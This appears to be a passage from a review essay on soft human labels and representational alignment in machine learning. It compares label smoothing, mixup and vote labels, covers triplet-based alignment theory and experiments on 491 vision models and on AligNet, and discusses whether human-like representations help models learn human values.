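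In the 2019 study, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further. As a control between smoothing and individual human labels, they gave every image in a class the same soft label, which reflected how people confuse that class with others. For DenseNet, cross-entropy on held-out vote labels, where lower is better, was 0.59 after further training with hard labels, 0.39 with these class-level labels and 0.32 with each image's own vote label. On CIFAR10.1 v4, the figures were 0.51, 0.42 and 0.40. Most of the gain therefore came from information about which classes people confuse, and information about individual images added a little more. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels by formula, reached 0.36 and 0.43 without any new human answers.

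Typicality labels did worse than hard labels at both dataset sizes. One reason may be that typicality isn't the same as certainty. A hairless dog is atypical, but few people would doubt that it is a dog. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* offers another reason. It divides the error in a soft label into error in the chosen class's probability and error in how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Extra information from annotators is most useful for reducing the second kind of error. Typicality labels split the remaining probability evenly, as smoothing does, and they may also get the chosen class's probability wrong.

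In the same paper's experiments, adding the one or two most likely alternatives to each hard label gave higher accuracy than label smoothing on all eight datasets. But a neural network supplied those alternatives, so the result doesn't show how well people would do at supplying them.

### Later comparisons

In the closest follow-up, *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used the same 10,000 images. They trained a ResNet on 8,000 and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten repetitions. Their hard labels are the majority choices from the same votes that make up the soft labels. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the hard labels came from the original dataset, so labels based on votes could also have helped by correcting mistakes.

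| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Vote labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |

Smoothing achieved nearly half of the improvement in cross-entropy, and mixup achieved about 80 per cent. Mixup also had the highest accuracy. Human labels had a clearer advantage in the last column, which measures whether the model is most uncertain about the images on which people disagree. Both artificial methods did worse on this measure than plain majority votes.

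Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote labels across all the images. The score rose to 2.297, about the same as for a uniform guess, and accuracy fell to 12 per cent. They conclude that each image needs its own label. But the shuffling gave most images the wrong class as well as the wrong uncertainty, so it would have ruined hard labels too. Shuffling labels only between images of the same class would be a fairer test.

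The most thorough comparison with smoothing uses text. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing and measured KL divergence, the part of cross-entropy that a perfect match with the human label would remove. The divergence was 0.226 for hard labels, 0.175 for the best smoothing and 0.136 for human labels, so smoothing again achieved more than half of the gain from human labels.

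Smoothing did almost nothing to improve the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement. The correlation was 0.487 with hard labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 with the five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 with human labels. The strongest smoothing did better than human labels on the most ambiguous third of the sentence pairs, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but much worse on the clearest third, with 0.265 against 0.121. Because smoothing uses a fixed formula, it can make a model less confident overall but can't teach it which items are ambiguous.

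The number of annotators needed depends on the goal. In Kohli's experiments, three annotators per item were enough for 81 per cent of the improvement in KL divergence but only 51 per cent of that in the correlation. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.

Soft labels made by a model are another cheap alternative. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, studied artificial images that blend two handwritten digits, with labels based on a classifier's probabilities. They had about six people per image say which digits they could see. The people's top choice differed from the artificial label for about a third of the images.

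On images where the annotators disagreed, a small network trained on the model-made labels had a KL divergence of 1.61 from the human answers. Training on the human majority choice lowered this to 0.91, and training on human soft labels lowered it to 0.48. About 60 per cent of the improvement therefore came from correcting the top class, and the rest came from the human weights. The study used simple digits and small networks, and newer models might produce better labels than the one it used.

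## From informative labels to representational alignment

In the supervision paper, every label stands for a set of answers to triplet questions. The distances inside a model also determine answers to such questions, so triplets can measure how closely a model and a person agree. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) developed this idea without Jacoby in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. They cite the four-author preprint of the supervision paper for the result that common kinds of label convert into triplets, and build a theory of representational alignment on that result.

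### Agreement on triplets

Alignment is the share of questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" on which two systems agree. Five photographs allow 5 × 4 × 3/2 = 30 such questions. A person's answers make one list of 30 yes-or-no entries, and the distances between the photographs inside a model make another. If the two lists match in 24 places, the alignment is 24/30, or 0.8. Two unrelated systems would agree on about half the questions, so the chance level is 0.5.

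These questions are about items alone, but class labels can only be used to answer questions that involve class centres. To connect the two, Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat learning a new class as finding where its centre lies among familiar items. Each label then provides some of the triplets that locate the centre, so a learner that needs fewer triplets also needs fewer labels.

The definition does not measure how much closer x is to y than to z. Across the models they tested, triplet agreement correlated at 0.992 with the rank correlation over all pairs, so triplets capture nearly everything in the ranking. It correlated at only 0.824 with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also uses the size of people's ratings.

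### Two treatments of noise

Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe teaching as a game. Alice sees a new object and can tell Bob about it only by answering triplet questions, and Bob interprets her answers in his own space. If the two disagree on a share ε of triplets, each answer has a probability ε of being wrong for Bob. This is a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with a fixed probability. Its capacity, the most information it can reliably carry per bit sent, is 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

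Bob needs on the order of d log n answers to place the object among n familiar ones in d dimensions if there is no disagreement, a result Sucholutsky and Griffiths take from Jamieson and Nowak. With disagreement, he needs at least on the order of d log n divided by the capacity.

In the supervision paper, Sucholutsky and colleagues had simply multiplied the number of constraints by 1 − ε. The two rules give very different results:

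| Error rate | Fraction kept (1 − ε) | Channel capacity | Answers needed per useful bit, by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Capacity is a better measure of how informative noisy labels are than the simpler rule, which counts the true answers. A learner can't tell which answers are true, and capacity accounts for the extra answers needed to find out. The noise comes from annotators' mistakes in the supervision paper and from differences between two spaces in the later one.

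The choice of rule can change which labels seem better to collect. Suppose soft labels yield five times as many constraints as hard labels, as they do for ten images in ten classes, but 30 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 5 per cent for hard labels. Soft labels then score higher than hard labels under the simpler rule (3.5 to 0.95) but lower under capacity (0.59 to 0.71). These error rates are invented, but the reversal may help explain why the softest human labels for CIFAR-10 recovered similarity less well than moderately soft ones. Neither rule is exact for real labels, because both treat errors as independent, whereas an annotator who misjudges one weight gets many comparisons wrong at once.

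### The predicted U-shape

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that few-shot learning, or learning from a few examples per class, should be best at very high or very low alignment and worst in the middle. This odd prediction follows from the last two rows of the table. If Bob learns that 90 per cent of Alice's answers come out reversed in his space, he can reverse them all and be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. If half come out reversed, reversing them all still leaves him wrong half the time. Capacity is therefore the same at ε and 1 − ε, and lowest at 0.5.

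In the softness experiments, the curve had the opposite shape, with the best recovery in the middle. The two results don't conflict, because softness is a property of the labels, while alignment describes the match between learner and teacher.

The derivation has two gaps. It compares the minimum number of answers that two learners need, but the learner with the lower minimum won't necessarily need fewer answers in practice. It also treats disagreements as random flips, but a real model's disagreements are systematic. A model might agree with people on only half of all triplets because its space is a fixed rearrangement of theirs, and a learner that worked out the rearrangement could use every answer.

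### The test on 491 vision models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They measured each network's alignment on six sets of images, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then left each network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output with 1 to 80 labelled examples per class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

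They also compared the networks on three harder relatives of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that most models get wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the usual classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the five most aligned networks, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned:

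| Test set | Alignment measure | Most aligned | Middle | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Triplets | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Triplets | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Triplets | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

Few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. Sucholutsky and Griffiths estimate that alignment predicts about 20 per cent of the variation in one-shot performance, which is a lot for a single measure.

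The averages in the table exaggerate the effect, because networks that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on related test sets. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, for example, is 0.81. After adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, the researchers found modest positive correlations, from 0.15 to 0.24, between accuracy on the three related sets and the squared distance of each network's alignment from the average.

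The ImageNet-A results are the most striking, but they are an awkward case for the theory. For images chosen to fool a model, Sucholutsky and Griffiths derive a steady improvement with alignment and no U-shape. They note that the U-shape could still appear because classification accuracy is only a crude proxy for the disagreement in their theorem. That is reasonable, but it means that either pattern would have been consistent with the theory.

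The evidence is weaker for the left side of the U. In the theory, low alignment helps only when it is below chance, because a learner can then reverse the answers. The statistical test instead uses distance from the average network, so it would count a network at chance as extreme if most others were well above chance. The sample also includes four networks from one family, BEiT, that had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. In a group of only five, they could account for much of the result, and they may learn well for reasons unrelated to alignment.

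Since the study compares existing networks, it can't show that raising a network's alignment would improve it. Some training choices, such as pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet, were associated with both higher alignment and better few-shot learning. The human judgments are averages over many people and may not match any one person's representation. The benefit also depends on the task. Alignment measured on everyday photographs predicted few-shot learning less well for pictures of clothing and even less well for handwritten digits. For problems such as protein folding, Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect that a model should match the physics rather than people.

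### When the learner is a person

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which Jacoby co-wrote with 13 others, reverses the arrangement, so that a machine teaches and people learn. In the study, 480 online participants saw a grid of either blank cells or stick-figure dinosaurs. Each cell belonged to a hidden class, and the classes filled either the grid's quadrants or its columns. The machine teacher revealed one labelled example per class, and the participant labelled the rest.

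The teacher chose the example nearest the centre of each class on its own copy of the grid. To lower alignment, the researchers shuffled the items on the teacher's copy, so an example that was central for the teacher might sit at the edge of the class for the participant. Alignment here measures how far items moved between the two grids, not the share of matching triplets.

Participants generally did better with more aligned teachers. All the teachers gave correct labels, and the researchers simulated mistakes afterwards by changing a share of the correct answers and marking the participants again. In the most quoted comparison, a teacher with a simulated error rate of 40 per cent and an alignment of 0.8 produced about the same accuracy as a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3.

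The simulated penalty is therefore mostly arithmetic. With four classes and a 40 per cent error rate, a participant who originally scored 80 per cent would drop to about 51 per cent. In the comparison, well-matched participants scored about as well as badly matched ones even after losing up to two-fifths of their marks. That is good evidence that alignment matters in this task. It is little evidence of how people cope with wrong labels, since a single wrong example could lead someone to mislabel a whole region or make them suspicious of the teacher.

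The effect was also less regular when the classes were columns. For blank cells, the correlation between alignment and accuracy across the six levels tested was 0.59, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Many participants seem not to have expected columns and labelled the grid in other patterns.

The researchers then simulated whole schools, with machines as both teachers and students. In one set of simulations, students scored an average of 0.38 when assigned by both alignment and teacher accuracy, 0.37 when everyone had the most accurate teacher, and 0.33 when assigned at random. The best possible assignment scored 0.43. Alignment had a large effect on individual teacher-student pairs, but using it this way barely improved the average over giving everyone the most accurate teacher.

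### Raising alignment on purpose

In *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2025), Jacoby and 32 coauthors try to give cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning a common vocabulary for this work. They divide it into three aims: measuring how similar two systems' representations are, bringing the representations into a shared space for direct comparison, and making them more similar. Both systems can be groups of people, as in one of their examples of measurement, Jacoby's work with Josh McDermott, which mapped the musical expectations of people in the United States and of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia.

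They argue that comparing representations can show whether one system is a good model of another, even when the two are built very differently. Their case for increasing alignment is more conditional. A closer match can be useful in itself, for instance in a computer model of the brain, or as a means to better performance. But in the preprint, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn that higher alignment doesn't always lead to better performance or more human-like behaviour, and cite the U-shape as an example. The 2025 version still lists the effect on behaviour as an open problem. This joint paper is weak evidence of what any one author thinks about AI risk.

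A more direct test is to change a model's alignment and see what happens. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with a method called AligNet, published in *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, and adjusted its representations to fit 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects. Its agreement with people on new trios rose from 44 to 62 per cent, where noise in the human answers limits any model to about 67 per cent.
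2. They used this adjusted network to label ten million trios of ImageNet pictures. Each label gives a probability to each of the three pairs for being the most alike, so it is a soft label for a triplet.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The second step avoids the cost of collecting human similarity judgments for every picture. People judged only 1,854 objects, and a model extended their judgments to more than a million pictures.

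To check the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On trios from three broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 33. After training, they all reached 66 to 69 per cent. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where DINOv1's score did not change.

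Performance on ordinary tasks improved too. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image datasets. On ImageNet-A, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Each comparison is between the same network before and after training, so differences in architecture or size can't explain the gains, though they might explain the results in the study of 491 networks.

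Human similarity structure may still not explain all of the improvement. The networks learned from SigLIP, which was trained on a great many captioned images, and they may have picked up other useful knowledge from it. Separating the two effects would require training the same networks on SigLIP's similarities without the human adjustment and comparing the results on the same tasks, which the before-and-after figures don't do. AligNet also doesn't settle whether the U-shape is real, since it makes every network more aligned with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity depends on context and varies between individuals and cultures, and that a network that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

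### Learning human values

If sharing people's representations helps a model learn what a dog is, it may also help the model learn what people consider wrong. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot penalized for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that similar acts are also wrong without trying them, and it can do so only if it groups acts roughly as people do.

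In the first version, from December 2023, Wynn and colleagues called representational alignment "a necessary (although not sufficient) condition for value alignment". Their evidence was a simulation with 100 imaginary actions, each with a random morality score. A learning program chose actions, received rewards based on the scores, and used a table of similarities to guess the value of actions it hadn't tried. The more the researchers corrupted the table, the worse the program did. But they had calculated the similarities from the morality scores, so the uncorrupted table already contained most of the information the program needed, and corrupting it was almost certain to make the program do worse.

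The published version uses human data and makes a weaker claim, that representational alignment is "helpful (although not sufficient)". Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how similar the actions were and scored them on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. The program now took its similarities from language models, which matched the human similarity ratings to different degrees. It learned from 25 actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

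For morality, the correlation between a language model's alignment and the average score of the chosen actions was 0.63 on the new actions. Most of the other qualities also showed a clear benefit on these actions. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because it depends on who is doing the action. In a control experiment where the program had to learn the length of each description, similarities based on length worked better than human ones. Human-like representations therefore help specifically with human values, rather than with every task.

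The evidence that more aligned models make learning safer is less consistent. During learning, these models led to slightly more bad actions for four of the ten qualities: morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. For morality, the correlation between alignment and bad actions was 0.14 during learning and −0.69 on new actions, so the benefit appeared mainly after learning ended.

The best evidence against necessity comes from another experiment in the paper, in which Wynn and colleagues had nine large language models play the game directly in text. These models had already been trained extensively to follow human preferences, and most averaged fewer than one immoral action. Alignment correlated at only 0.10 with the average score and −0.16 with the number of immoral actions. Direct training on human preferences may make differences in representation matter much less. As the researchers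 suggest, the game may also have been too easy to reveal their effect.

The claim of necessity also fits poorly with the theory behind it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths concluded that alignment is often sufficient for learning from few examples but not necessary, since a learner whose representations are consistently opposite to those of humans can correct itself. The program in the values experiments cannot do this because it takes its table of similarities as given, so its errors grow steadily as alignment falls. It remains open whether a more flexible system would need human-like representations. Even a system that had them might not act on what it learned. The experiments could not test this, because the human scores were the program's reward and it had no other goal.
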